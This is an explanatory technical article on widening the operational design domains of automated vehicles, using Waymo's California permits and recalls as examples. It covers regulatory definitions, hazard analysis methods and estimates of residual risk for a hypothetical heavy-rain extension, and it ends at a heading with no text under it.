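# Widening the operational design domain of automated vehicles: engineering investment, hazard analysis and residual risk

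## What an operational design domain is and why developers widen it

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which engineers have designed an automated vehicle to drive itself. It covers the places, kinds of road, speeds, weather and hours in which the vehicle may operate. A robotaxi, or driverless taxi, might have an ODD of one city's streets, below 45 miles per hour, in dry weather. The vehicle should not drive itself outside those conditions, even if it could cope. Regulators such as California's approve vehicles for a stated ODD, so a company that wants to carry riders on freeways or through snow has to widen the ODD first. Engineers call each added set of conditions an extension, and each extension has its own hazards, costs and evidence.

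### The system and its task

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), also known as J3016, a voluntary standard from SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. The driving task is the moment-to-moment work of steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and recognising what is on it, responding, planning manoeuvres, and signalling with lights or horn. It does not include choosing the destination or departure time. Automatic emergency braking is not an ADS because it acts only for a moment and leaves the driver in charge.

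SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, and a system counts as an ADS only from Level 3 upward. Level 3 and Level 4 systems both do the whole driving task inside an ODD, but they differ in who handles the fallback, SAE's term for the response when something breaks or the vehicle reaches the edge of its ODD. At Level 3, a person must be ready to handle it. If a Level 3 system for freeway traffic jams comes upon a crash scene, it alerts the person in the driver's seat and keeps driving for at least several seconds while that person takes over. A Level 4 system must be able to manage the fallback alone, so everyone on board can be asleep. Driverless robotaxis operate at Level 4. Level 5 has no ODD, because a Level 5 vehicle could drive wherever a typically skilled human reasonably could.

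A Level 4 vehicle that cannot continue its trip must reach a minimal risk condition. SAE defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Pulling onto the shoulder qualifies, and stopping in the travel lane can too. California's old rules used the phrase "low-risk operating condition". *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a marked-up draft of new rules from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), replaces that phrase with SAE's term. The change hardly matters on a quiet street, but on a fast road in heavy rain, stopping in the lane may be dangerous because following drivers see the stopped car late. A developer who relies on such stops ought to show that the vehicle can usually get somewhere safer.

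### The domain on paper and the conditions on the road

SAE defines the ODD as the "operating conditions under which" a system or feature "is specifically designed to function". Its examples are environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. California long had its own definition, in section 227.02(j) of Title 13 of its regulations, which described the ODD as the "specific operating domain(s)" in which a system's maker designed it "to properly operate". That definition included geographic area, roadway type, speed range, weather, daylight or darkness, and other constraints.

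The California DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, as Reuters reported in *California adopts new rules* (2026). The adopted text of the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines the operational design domain (ODD) in section 227.02(mm) in nearly the same words as SAE, but omits "geographical" from the list of restrictions. The omission probably changes nothing in practice, because both lists are open-ended and manufacturers still need approval for new areas. California's old list is more useful for drafting an ODD, since it covers the area, road type, speed, weather and hours that a developer has to specify.

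The manufacturer chooses the ODD. Its limits generally reflect what the technology can do, but SAE notes that revenue potential and risk management may also shape them. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for Describing an Operational Design Domain* (2020), which aims to give developers and public agencies a common vocabulary, also leaves the manufacturer to define the ODD, based on "numerous factors". An ODD's limits are therefore poor evidence of where a vehicle's abilities end, since a company may leave out a road that would earn it little.

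SAE states that a feature has only one ODD, however many variables go into it, and that the feature works as designed only when every variable is within its limits at the same time. Adding heavy rain to an ODD that already includes freeways therefore adds heavy rain on freeways, unless the developer writes an exception. An ODD with four road types, three classes of weather, and both day and night has 24 combinations, and a fourth class of weather adds eight more.

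Vehicles can encounter road conditions outside the specification. In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, Shakeri (2024) objects that SAE never relates the ODD to the world around it, and introduces the term "operational domain" to do so. The operational domain is the physical surroundings in which vehicles actually travel, including terrain, roads, weather and traffic. The ODD is the part of the operational domain in which engineers designed a particular system to operate safely. An ODD specification is the finite list of statements that defines that part.

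In Shakeri's example, the system may operate on motorways, where pedestrians are prohibited, at up to 60 kilometres per hour. To make these three conditions checkable, Shakeri turns each into an attribute with a value at a given time and place: road type equals motorway, pedestrian present equals false, and speed is below 60. Software on the vehicle can then test the conditions during the drive, which engineers call ODD monitoring.

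Translating a legal prohibition on pedestrians into the condition "pedestrian present equals false" changes its meaning. If a stranded motorist walks along the shoulder, the prohibition still holds, but the condition becomes false and the vehicle has left its ODD. If the ODD specifies only the prohibition, the developer must design the vehicle to drive safely past the motorist, whereas if it requires that no pedestrian be present, the vehicle must detect the motorist and fall back. People who read the statement differently would disagree about whether a crash with that motorist happened inside the ODD, and about whose analysis had failed.

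Changing conditions can also make it hard to say when a vehicle has left its ODD. SAE notes that rain or worn lane lines can come and go quickly, and that a brief change is not necessarily an exit from the ODD. In its example, a Level 3 highway feature needs visible lane lines. It uses a digital map and the car ahead to get through a short faded stretch, but asks the human to take over when a longer one follows. Developers have to choose how long a lapse to tolerate. A developer who writes "moderate rain" into an ODD has to establish what the vehicle can measure and decide how long the reading may exceed the limit before the vehicle must stop.

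### Waymo's California domain

Waymo runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. On 21 November 2025, the California DMV approved a wider ODD for the company's vehicles in the state. Waymo reproduced the statement on the wider ODD in its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees paid passenger service.

The statement is short and very broad. It covers freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads and other roadways, along with parking lots and driveways, at all speed limits and at all hours of day and night. It includes all rain, fog and other weather conditions, except that for now there is no driverless operation when snow or ice accumulation on the roadway is widespread. Waymo's snow programme aims to close this gap. Falling snow alone does not trigger the exception. The statement gives no number for "widespread", but the vehicle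 needs some working threshold to apply the term.

The "all rain" claim means only that the vehicle can drive in a downpour at a speed the ADS selects. Waymo notes that its ADS tends to drive more slowly as fog thickens or rainfall increases.

The rest of the ODD is a map of two areas, one in Northern and one in Southern California, which included Sacramento and San Diego for the first time. Only the map had changed since the DMV's previous approval on 17 March 2025, so the permitted ODD already covered freeways, all speed limits and all rain by that spring. But Waymo did not begin offering freeway rides to the public until November 2025, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*.

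A clause headed "Dynamic Operating Parameters" accounts for gaps of this kind. Waymo may change the operating parameters of some or all of its vehicles at various times, and may restrict them at certain hours, around certain road features or in certain weather. Another passage lets it change the geographic area in the same way. Waymo has designed the ADS to be capable of reaching a minimal risk condition if a vehicle meets conditions outside the parameters that apply to it. The clause is useful for safety because the company can restrict operations within hours without filing anything. However, a San Diego resident cannot learn from the public ODD whether the cars will operate during a storm that night.

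### Permission, scope and the limits of the day

Three nested sets of limits determine the conditions in which an automated vehicle can operate. The permitted ODD is what a regulator has approved, and the developer must apply to widen it. The developer's approved scope is the part of the permitted ODD that the company's own safety process has cleared for service. Daily operating limits narrow that scope further, keeping vehicles out of certain places, hours or weather based on the day's forecast and closures.

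*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, describes the company's response to a flood. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo vehicle came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be impassable, slowed down, and kept going. The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to narrow what it calls the "approved scope of operation", excluding more conditions with a raised risk of meeting a flooded, higher-speed road. Four days later, its Safety Board decided on a recall, which covered 3,791 driving systems.

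None of this required a new permit. Waymo's California statement allowed driving in all rain, and the company was free to operate more narrowly. The change of scope was a standing decision about flood-prone fast roads. The streets the fleet avoids on a particular wet evening depend on that decision and the weather, and can change by the next morning. Similarly, a Waymo safety committee restricted freeway driving that spring although the California ODD lists freeways, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

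Regulators and emergency officials can also restrict where and how automated vehicles operate. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* allows the department to reduce a company's fleet size, ODD or operating hours, or to require a person in the vehicle. From July 2026, manufacturers of light driverless vehicles must also certify that they will direct their fleets out of an area within two minutes of an emergency official's message.

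Anybody judging a fleet's safety needs to know whether a claim refers to the approved scope or the daily limits. Exposure is how often a vehicle meets a given situation, usually counted per million miles. It depends on both the scope and the limits, so it cannot be determined from the permit alone. Waymo has permission to drive in heavy rain on Californian freeways, but its crash record is evidence about those conditions only to the extent that its vehicles have driven in them. A good record built mostly on dry streets would give a regulator rather little evidence about wet freeways. A company with a permit as broad as Waymo's may make its largest practical expansions under its existing permit, so hazard analysis cannot wait for the permit to change.

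### What a wider domain brings

California's rules give a fair list of the ways to widen an ODD. A manufacturer must file an amended application before it adds a road type, raises the vehicle's maximum speed by more than 15 mph, enters a new area, removes a restriction such as a weather exclusion, or changes its days or hours of operation. It must also file one for a new vehicle model or automation level. The application must include an updated safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. The manufacturer must also have driven 25,000 autonomous test miles on public roads throughout the intended ODD, half the mileage required for a first permit.

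Under the DMV's speed threshold, an increase from 45 to 60 mph would not by itself require an application, even though a vehicle has about 78 percent more kinetic energy at 60 mph than at 45. A developer should treat the increase as an extension of the operational design domain whether or not the DMV does.

Ridership grows faster than the service area because a trip's start, end and every road between them must lie inside the ODD. If half of a city's trip ends lie in the service area and people choose starts and destinations independently, the fleet can serve a quarter of all trips. Widening the area to cover 80 percent of trip ends raises that share to 64 percent. Real trips are short and cluster in neighbourhoods, so the actual gain is smaller, but adding new districts still makes more trips possible from the existing ones.

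Developers usually expand the permitted road types and speeds together, because freeway access is of little use if the vehicle cannot keep up with traffic. Faster roads shorten long journeys, make airport trips practical and free the vehicle sooner for the next rider.

Developers add weather conditions to the ODD mainly to avoid interrupting service. Software can route around a fixed geographic boundary, but rain can start in the middle of a trip. If a fleet's ODD excludes heavy rain, the operator has to bring vehicles in before each storm or let them stop when a storm catches them, and riders learn not to rely on the service. Adding heavy rain to the ODD also prevents some dangerous stops on wet, fast roads, but it adds some dangerous driving. The developer has to estimate which effect is larger, and the answer depends on the road, the storm and the vehicle.

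Longer hours spread the cost of the vehicle over more miles, since its purchase price is the same whether it works ten hours a day or twenty. The other extensions have a similar effect because software, mapping, depots and the staff who give remote assistance (advice from a distant person to an ADS that keeps doing the driving) cost much the same over a wide range of mileage. If these fixed costs are *F* a year and the fleet drives *M* miles a year, the fixed cost per mile is *F/M*. An extension that raises mileage by a quarter cuts that figure by a fifth. But the extension also adds fixed costs, so it is financially worthwhile only if the new miles earn more than they cost to open up.

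Waymo's record suggests that operators find widening the ODD worthwhile. The DMV approved wider California ODDs for the company on 11 January 2024 (Waymo, *Advice Letter 0002*, 2024), on 17 March 2025 (Waymo, *Advice Letter 0003*, 2025) and again in November 2025. By January 2026 Waymo was providing more than 450,000 paid driverless trips a week across four states.

### Design investment and residual risk

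A developer pays for an extension in two ways. Design investment is the money, staff time, hardware, data and testing that go into a vehicle before it may drive in new conditions. Residual risk is the expected harm that remains after all the chosen measures are in place. For a single hazard, meaning a vehicle behaviour or state that can lead to harm in some driving situation, a simple estimate is

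residual risk = miles driven × exposure per mile × chance of a crash at each exposure × average harm per crash

and the total is the sum over all the hazards. The total will not be zero. The DMV approves an application when it is satisfied that the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury, which concedes that some risk is reasonable and attaches no number to it.

Most design investment comes once, before the first passenger, while residual risk builds up with every mile. Doubling the planned mileage doubles the harm that a better sensor would prevent and barely changes the cost of developing it, though each extra vehicle still needs the part. A measure that seems too expensive for a small pilot can therefore be worth buying for a large fleet. Developers can also lower residual risk with little design investment by setting operating limits, such as keeping the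 vehicles parked in the worst storms, but they lose some of the trips that made widening the domain attractive.

The developer pays for the design, but passengers and other road users bear much of the remaining risk, and most of the other road users never agreed to it. When a company concludes that making the system more robust was not worth the expense, a reviewer should check whose losses it counted.

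Suppose a hypothetical robotaxi operator wants its fleet to drive in heavy rain on faster roads, covering about 10 million miles a year for five years. At that rate, the fleet would cover the 25,000 test miles California requires in less than a day, so the argument for operating in the rain has to rest on much more than the legal minimum.

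## Specifying an extension and listing its hazards

A safety engineer cannot analyse an extension described only as "heavy rain on faster roads". The description doesn't specify how hard the rain may fall, where and over what period it is measured, which roads count as faster, or how much water may lie on them. The developer has to settle these points before anyone lists hazards, because the hazards depend on them.

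### Writing the extension as a change

Developers describe an ODD with a taxonomy, a standard list of the attributes that a driving environment can have. The British specification PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), divides these attributes into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery is whatever does not move, such as road surfaces and tunnels. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, light and radio connections. Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the automated vehicle's own speed. The international standard ISO 34503:2023 later drew on PAS 1883. The publisher, BSI, withdrew the 2020 version in March 2025, but it is still a good example of how much a specification has to define. *PAS 1883:2025* (BSI, 2025) is now a guide to using the ISO standard.

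Khastgir classes rain as heavy at 7.6 to 50 mm/h, violent at 50 to 100 mm/h, and a cloudburst above that. Developers may choose other classes, but they must state the period and area over which they average the rate, since rain varies within seconds and over tens of metres. An hourly average can hide a cloudburst. For example, ten minutes at 120 mm/h followed by fifty minutes at 12 mm/h average 30 mm/h, which is in the heavy class.

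Rainfall is also a poor guide to how much water is on the road. Water collects where the surface dips, and a road floods when water arrives faster than the drains remove it. PAS 1883 therefore lists standing water and flooded roadways as attributes of the road surface, separate from the weather. The organisers of the Capri project, an off-road trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, allowed rain up to 10 mm/h and shallow standing water, but no flooded surfaces.

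Written as a change to a structured description, the hypothetical fleet's extension might look like this (all values invented):

| Condition on roads with limits above 45 mph | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain, 7.6 to 50 mm/h, averaged over one minute | Outside the ODD | Inside |
| Violent rain and cloudbursts, above 50 mm/h | Outside | Outside |
| Standing water | Outside | Inside, up to a stated depth |
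| Flooded roadway | Outside | Outside |
| Maximum vehicle speed in heavy rain | No value needed | Falls as rainfall rises |

The company did not ask for standing water, but it comes with heavy rain and stays after the rain has stopped, so a vehicle can be in the new conditions under a clear sky. The speed row is awkward because it ties one attribute to another. Khastgir gives the example of a vehicle with a maximum of 70 mph in the dry and 40 mph in rain, and notes that a tabular checklist captures such dependencies badly. The worked example in PAS 1883 puts them in a separate list of exceptions, such as "In rainfall we do not allow [motorways]."

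A description also needs a rule for attributes that nobody mentioned. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a permissive description, which includes everything the writer did not exclude, from a restrictive one, which includes only what the writer listed. Waymo's Californian weather clause, which excludes only snow and ice on the road, is permissive. If the writer forgets hail, only a permissive description lets the vehicle drive in it. The restrictive form is probably better for an extension, at least where the vehicle can detect the conditions it meets. PAS 1883 creates a similar risk of including conditions by oversight, because a developer who writes only a general term must satisfy everything under it. "Motorways", for example, includes those where signs change the speed limit, even if nobody considered them.

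Skoglund and colleagues wrote their ODD in a configuration language, so that software rejects any value outside an allowed range. They also want developers to record a reason and an approval for every change. A reviewer can then read an extension line by line as the difference between two files.

### Tracing what the change invalidates

Each changed line of the specification may invalidate an earlier safety analysis. For example, an engineer may have judged a camera fault tolerable because the lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, could see far enough alone, which may not be true in heavy rain. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for failures of electrical and electronic systems, requires a change impact analysis, in which engineers assess the risk and cost of a change before they make it. According to *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), this remains labour-intensive,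 and nearly 65 percent of practitioners regard managing changed requirements as a significant challenge. The work is slow partly because links between documents often point to a whole model instead of the affected element inside it, so someone has to search by hand. According to *Towards the adoption of model-based engineering for the development of safety-critical systems* (2021), safety engineers in industry usually review every table of failure modes and every fault tree, a diagram of how faults combine into an accident, after each modification.

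*ODD Change Management*, from the German software engineering research institute Fraunhofer IESE, covers three cases. A developer may widen a small ODD over time, move a vehicle to another region, or transfer it to another field, such as from a warehouse to public roads. In each case the developer has already paid for an expensive analysis and wants to repeat as little of it as possible. *Concept and Metamodel to Support Cross-Domain Safety Analysis for ODD Expansion* (Reich, Hillen and colleagues, 2023) sets out the underlying concept.

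Engineers using the method first model the environment using a standard taxonomy. They then link the model's elements to the safety work that depends on them, such as an event in a fault tree or a situation in a hazard analysis. To compare two ODDs, they attach the elements of both to shared abstract concepts. A warehouse worker and a pedestrian can both come under "Humans at Risk", so a requirement that protects one may also apply to the other. An algorithm then follows the links from whatever has changed and lists the elements and requirements that need attention.

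For the hypothetical fleet, the changed elements are rainfall, standing water and speed. Their links should lead to every analysis that relied on tyre grip, sensor range or stopping distance, and an engineer can mark each conclusion as still valid, in need of a new rating, or void. Elements without links deserve as much attention, because nobody has analysed those conditions. Fraunhofer's tool can help find them.

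But software can follow only the links that somebody recorded. If an engineer assumed a dry road without writing it down, the software cannot trace that assumption, so a careful reviewer will also check a sample of the analyses it marked as unaffected. Fraunhofer IESE, which sells help with the method, has tried it with industrial customers but gives no figures for the effort saved. In the wider field, *Navigating the landscape of operational design domains* (2025), a mapping study of the research, reports many open challenges and few established methods.

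### Why a map boundary is not enough

An ODD includes more than a geographic boundary, though that is the part riders and journalists see. The hypothetical fleet's extension leaves that boundary unchanged. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) argue that developers have to validate the ODD, the objects and events that the vehicle must detect and respond to, the vehicle's manoeuvres, and its handling of faults. In general, developers must address the combinations of all four.

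A hypothetical example shows how fast the number of cases grows. Heavy rain alone, on two kinds of road (freeway lanes and ramps), with two surface states (wet or with standing water), three light levels and three traffic densities, gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations of conditions. Six manoeuvres, ten kinds of object or event, and four fault states (no fault and three common ones) bring the total to 36 × 6 × 10 × 4 = 8,640. At an hour each, one engineer would need more than four working years to work through them.

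Nobody tests every combination of operating conditions separately. In many combinations the vehicle faces the same problem and solves it the same way, and the developer can merge these if it can justify doing so. For each of the rest, Koopman and Fratrik say the developer can either place the combination outside the ODD or show that the vehicle handles it. They warn against dismissing any combination as unlikely. A hypothetical fleet that drives ten million miles a year would encounter a combination that occurs once in a million miles about ten times a year.

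Separate limits on each attribute can also mislead about what a fleet has experienced. A company may have plenty of data at 65 mph and plenty in heavy rain, but none at 65 mph in heavy rain. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, build the boundary from recorded conditions instead. Each record *i* becomes an anchor with an affinity α<sub>i</sub>(x), which is 1 at the recorded point and falls towards 0 with distance from it. The overall affinity of a new condition x is

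α(x) = 1 − ∏ (1 − α<sub>i</sub>(x))

and the condition counts as inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold that engineers calibrate on records they held back. An empty corner between two well-covered ranges then falls outside automatically. Christensen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on an aviation problem, so its value for road vehicles is still open. It also depends on somebody having sorted the records correctly into those that belong in the ODD and those that do not, since a drive through a storm may have ended well by luck.

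### Setting the boundary by measurement

A developer should not set the limit at 50 mm/h only because a rain class ends there. Cho's (2020) Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) framework for driver-automation integrated systems*, drew the boundary around the set of conditions with an acceptable level of risk and demonstrated the idea on a simple forward collision avoidance system. A patent, *System, device and method of identifying and updating the operational design domain*, covers a similar procedure for a whole service area. Engineers evaluate the ADS over a proposed map under a range of weather, keep the portion with bounded risk, and redraw it as data come in. For an extension, however, measuring crash risk in heavy rain on fast roads requires driving there, which the fleet is not yet allowed to do, so developers have to measure a proxy.

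Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri used detection range to specify an ODD in *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles* (2024). Their example was a system that keeps a car in its lane on a motorway at up to 130 km/h. For that speed, a United Nations regulation requires the system to detect what lies ahead at a distance of at least 150 metres. In a driving simulator, they measured the farthest distance at which different sensors detected another car. A camera alone detected it at up to 204.8 metres by day but only 135.0 metres at night. Adding lidar raised the night range to 193.4 metres. The camera-only car therefore falls 15 metres short of the requirement at night, and its developer must either add a sensor or shrink the ODD.

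Eichenseer and colleagues chose to shrink it, and wrote that the system shall not operate at night "up to speed of 130 km/h". Read literally, this keeps the car off the road all night. Since the regulation sets different ranges for different speeds, the measurement seems to support only a lower speed limit after dark. The underlying condition is that the vehicle can stop within the distance it can see:

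v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ R

where v is speed, t the delay before braking starts, a the deceleration the tyres can deliver, and R the detection range. Heavy rain reduces R and a together. So the boundary is a curve that gives a maximum speed for each rate of rain, which is what the last row of the invented table calls for.

The simulation did not include rain, and the three researchers left rain measurements to manufacturers, who know their own sensors. Even careful measurements would cover only one kind of danger. A vehicle that detects a stopped car at 200 metres may still mistake a flooded dip for wet asphalt, so a boundary based on detection range cannot replace a list of hazards.

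### Starting from failures, surroundings and commands

The methods for finding hazards differ mainly in where they start, and an engineer who uses only one will predictably miss some hazards. ISO 26262 analyses start from the vehicle's functions. Engineers take a function such as braking, suppose that its electronics fail, and work out what would happen in each driving situation, rating severity and exposure. When they apply this method to heavy rain, they mostly find known failures with new consequences. A failed camera washer pump hardly matters on a dry evening, but behind a lorry in heavy rain it can leave the camera blind within seconds. A brake fault that pulls the car slightly to one side is a nuisance on dry asphalt but may cause a spin on a film of water. There are many driving situations to consider, and Fraunhofer IESE found that large language models can speed up this part of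 the work.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is not good enough for the conditions. It calls its goal the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). A triggering condition is a feature of the surroundings that sets off hazardous behaviour, such as spray that hides a stopped car. The weakness it exposes is called a functional insufficiency, which may lie in the specification or in performance. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) sets out the process. Engineers start from the specification, including the ODD, and decide what level of risk would be reasonable. They identify insufficiencies and triggering conditions and estimate how often these would lead to a hazard. If the risk is too high, they modify the system and repeat the analysis. Once the risk looks reasonable, they test the known unsafe scenarios, search for unknown ones, evaluate the residual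 risk and release the vehicle. What they learn in operation feeds back into the first step.

The standard sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Ordinary motorway driving in drizzle is, for most developers, known and not hazardous. A stopped car behind a curtain of spray is known and hazardous until someone fixes the problem. The most important area for an extension contains the hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of. Developers sometimes draw the areas as boxes and show the hazardous ones shrinking. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) repeats the standard's caution that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A company could make 200 rain scenarios non-hazardous and barely lower the expected harm. The standard also doesn't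 specify how few hazardous scenarios are acceptable. It suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk and leaves the numbers to the developer, as *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) points out.

Searching for triggering conditions in rain adds entries to the hazard list that a study of failures would miss. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety researcher Koopman recalls an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. He also describes a road that is still damp after the rain has stopped. A model trained on separate clusters of dry and wet data may treat such a road as dry or wet, though the road behaves differently from both. Extending operation to heavy rain means driving many more miles on damp roads.

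Triggering conditions are hard to rate because they are not independent of the situations in which they matter. Developers following ISO 21448 have to account for this dependence. Suppose, hypothetically, that stopped cars are three times as common in heavy rain as in other conditions. An analyst who multiplies the overall frequency of stopped cars by the share of miles driven in heavy rain will understate exposure to stopped cars in heavy rain nearly threefold.

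Data can reveal triggering conditions that no engineer proposed. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) uses a statistical test to find them. Engineers model how perception should err under the conditions they know about, then test each recorded scene against the model at a significance level α. If the model is complete, about αN of N scenes should fail by chance. If noticeably more fail, the model is probably missing a condition, and the engineers add a new one. In a rain campaign, the test might show that errors cluster on one resurfaced stretch of road before engineers know the cause.

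In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), engineers draw a diagram of who controls what. For a robotaxi service, it includes the ADS, the dispatch software and the remote assistants. For each command, the engineers consider when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, or to give it too early or too late, and what feedback might mislead whoever gives it. In heavy rain, dispatch software might withdraw the fleet from a freeway and send every car down the same ramp into a low-lying underpass. A remote assistant might confirm that a lane is clear from a video image smeared with water. In both cases, every component does what its designers intended. The car in Waymo's April 2026 flood recall, which detected water, slowed and drove on, would appear in such an analysis as a case where a stop command was needed but not given.

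### Starting from words, lists and recordings

Guideword analysis is a structured form of brainstorming. In HAZOP, the version that came from the process industries, engineers apply words such as "less", "more", "late" and "none" to each element of a design. For the rain estimate, "late" means that the vehicle slows down only after it has entered the downpour, and "none" means that its rain sensor indicates dry weather throughout the storm.

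*Systematizing the Unusual* (Czarnecki, 2026) applies guidewords to the road environment. Its method, GOBI, combines several dozen guidewords for trouble, such as "flooded", "exploding", "obscured" and "unsecured", with an ontology, a structured vocabulary of everything a road environment can contain. Combining "flooded" with "tunnel" gives flooding inside a tunnel, and combining "exploding" with "manhole" gives an exploding manhole. New York's fire department had nearly 4,000 dispatches for exploding manholes between 2009 and 2018, and heavy rain that gets into underground utilities can contribute to such explosions. An engineer who starts with the vehicle's brakes or cameras is unlikely to identify this hazard.

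Checklists let analysts use what other people have already learned. Koopman and Fratrik list factors along each of their four axes, and several relate to rain but not to rainfall itself. These include water-filled potholes, washed-out bridges, an empty reservoir of sensor cleaning fluid, cargo blown into the road, and the temporary traffic rules that apply during a hurricane evacuation. A list is useful for factors like the evacuation rules, which an analyst would not find by examining the sensors or commands. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, also has long lists of hazards for writers of safety cases. Koopman and Fratrik describe their list as almost certainly incomplete, and add that getting every item on it right would still not establish that a vehicle is safe.

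Recordings of real roads reveal hazards that nobody imagined. The public datasets that automated-vehicle companies release are little use for finding them, because they contain mostly uneventful driving. Czarnecki instead used videos the public had posted online, many of them from dashboard cameras, which about 30 percent of vehicles in the United States carry. People upload what startled them, and this bias makes the videos more useful for finding hazards.

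GOBI has five steps. The analyst builds the ontology, applies the guidewords to it, analyses each resulting condition for risks, causes and proper responses, searches for recordings that show it, and annotates them. The analyst adds any new findings from the recordings to the ontology and the list of conditions, and may then need to revise older annotations. In one clip from Ontario, a truck's tyre bursts and the truck veers out of control into oncoming traffic. Czarnecki's annotation marks eleven hazardous conditions in under four seconds of footage, including the dust cloud from the burst tyre.

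The catalogue so far holds 347 hazardous conditions, with 893 videos and 344 images, mostly from the United States and Canada. About a hundred of the conditions came from a first pass with guidewords, in which GPT-4 and GPT-5 helped generate candidates. Czarnecki found the other 250 or so while searching for and analysing recordings. This suggests that a list written entirely at a desk will be well short of complete. The counts are not a fair comparison of the two methods, though, because the guideword pass had already covered the conditions that were easier to find, and the catalogue splits some categories finely, especially objects on the road.

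For heavy rain, the catalogue includes tyre spray, aquaplaning, pooled water, lane markings that are slippery when wet, spray blowing over a bridge in high wind, and water surging up through a manhole. The frequency of a condition among the clips is a poor guide to its frequency on the road, so the catalogue cannot be used to estimate exposure. Nearly all the clips show human drivers, so the ISO 21448 search has to find hazards peculiar to an ADS, such as lidar returns from spray that the software takes for a solid object. Czarnecki suggests collecting external conditions first, then using STPA to find the commands that would be unsafe in them.

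*Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) recommends recording, for each triggering condition on the list, the measures taken, the remaining risk, and figures such as the hours of testing before a hazardous behaviour appeared. A reviewer can then see which entries rest on evidence and which on an engineer's opinion.

### Estimating what the list lacks

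No developer can list the hazards missing from the list, but it is possible to estimate how often they will turn up. Suppose the hypothetical fleet's test vehicles have recorded 400 events in heavy rain, each one a case where the vehicle or its safety driver had to deal with something out of the ordinary, and engineers have sorted them into types. Twelve types have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next event belongs to a new type is

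f₁/n = 12/400 = 3%

where f₁ is the number of types that occurred once and n the number of events. (The figures are invented.) The reasoning is easiest to follow backwards. Take one event out of the record and check whether its type still appears among the remaining 399. It will be missing only if that event was the sole example of its type, and this is true of 12 events in 400.

With only 12 such types, the estimate is rough. If chance variation in the count is about its square root, or 3.5, then anything from 1 to 5 percent is plausible, and the range widens if many types occurred exactly twice. The formula gives the combined frequency of the missing types, not their number, so the 3 percent could be a single fairly common hazard that happened not to show up or thousands of very rare ones.

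The estimate assumes that events are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Rain tends to violate these assumptions because weather makes events arrive together. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) notes that rare cases may be correlated by date, weather, location or public events. If all 400 events came from five storms, the record is in some respects closer to a sample of five. A developer can check this by leaving out one storm at a time and calculating what share of its events belong to types absent from the other four. If that share is well above 3 percent, it is the better estimate for the next storm.

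How finely engineers divide the types matters just as much. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extended the Good–Turing approach to estimate how much of a system's future operation will fall into states with too few examples in the data. They sorted about 1,500 short recordings from wearable motion sensors by activity alone, which gave 14 states. Adding sensor tilt raised the number to 44, then adding movement intensity raised it to 78, and the poorly covered share grew each time. With a still finer division, about 95 percent of operation fell into states with fewer than five examples. They got the same 95 percent from 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code and took the match as a sign that the method is general. But a few hundred records in very many categories would give a high figure in almost any field, so the match is probably due in large part to how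 finely they sorted the data.

For the hypothetical fleet, engineers can treat "stopped vehicle in spray" as one type, or as twenty if they separate lorries from cars, lanes from shoulders and day from night. That choice alone can raise the estimate from 3 percent to 30 percent. A developer should fix the types before counting, and a sensible rule is to group two events only if the same vehicle response would deal with both. A reviewer who sees a very low estimate should first check how broad the types are.

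The estimate has two gaps even when the types are well chosen. An event is recorded only if the vehicle or a person notices it, so f₁ and n both omit hazards that the sensors cannot detect and that have not yet caused harm. The estimate also counts harmless and deadly events equally. Pal and colleagues suggest multiplying the probability of each state by a weight for its consequences, but any weight for a type that nobody has encountered is a guess.

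### Whether fixing rare cases one by one works

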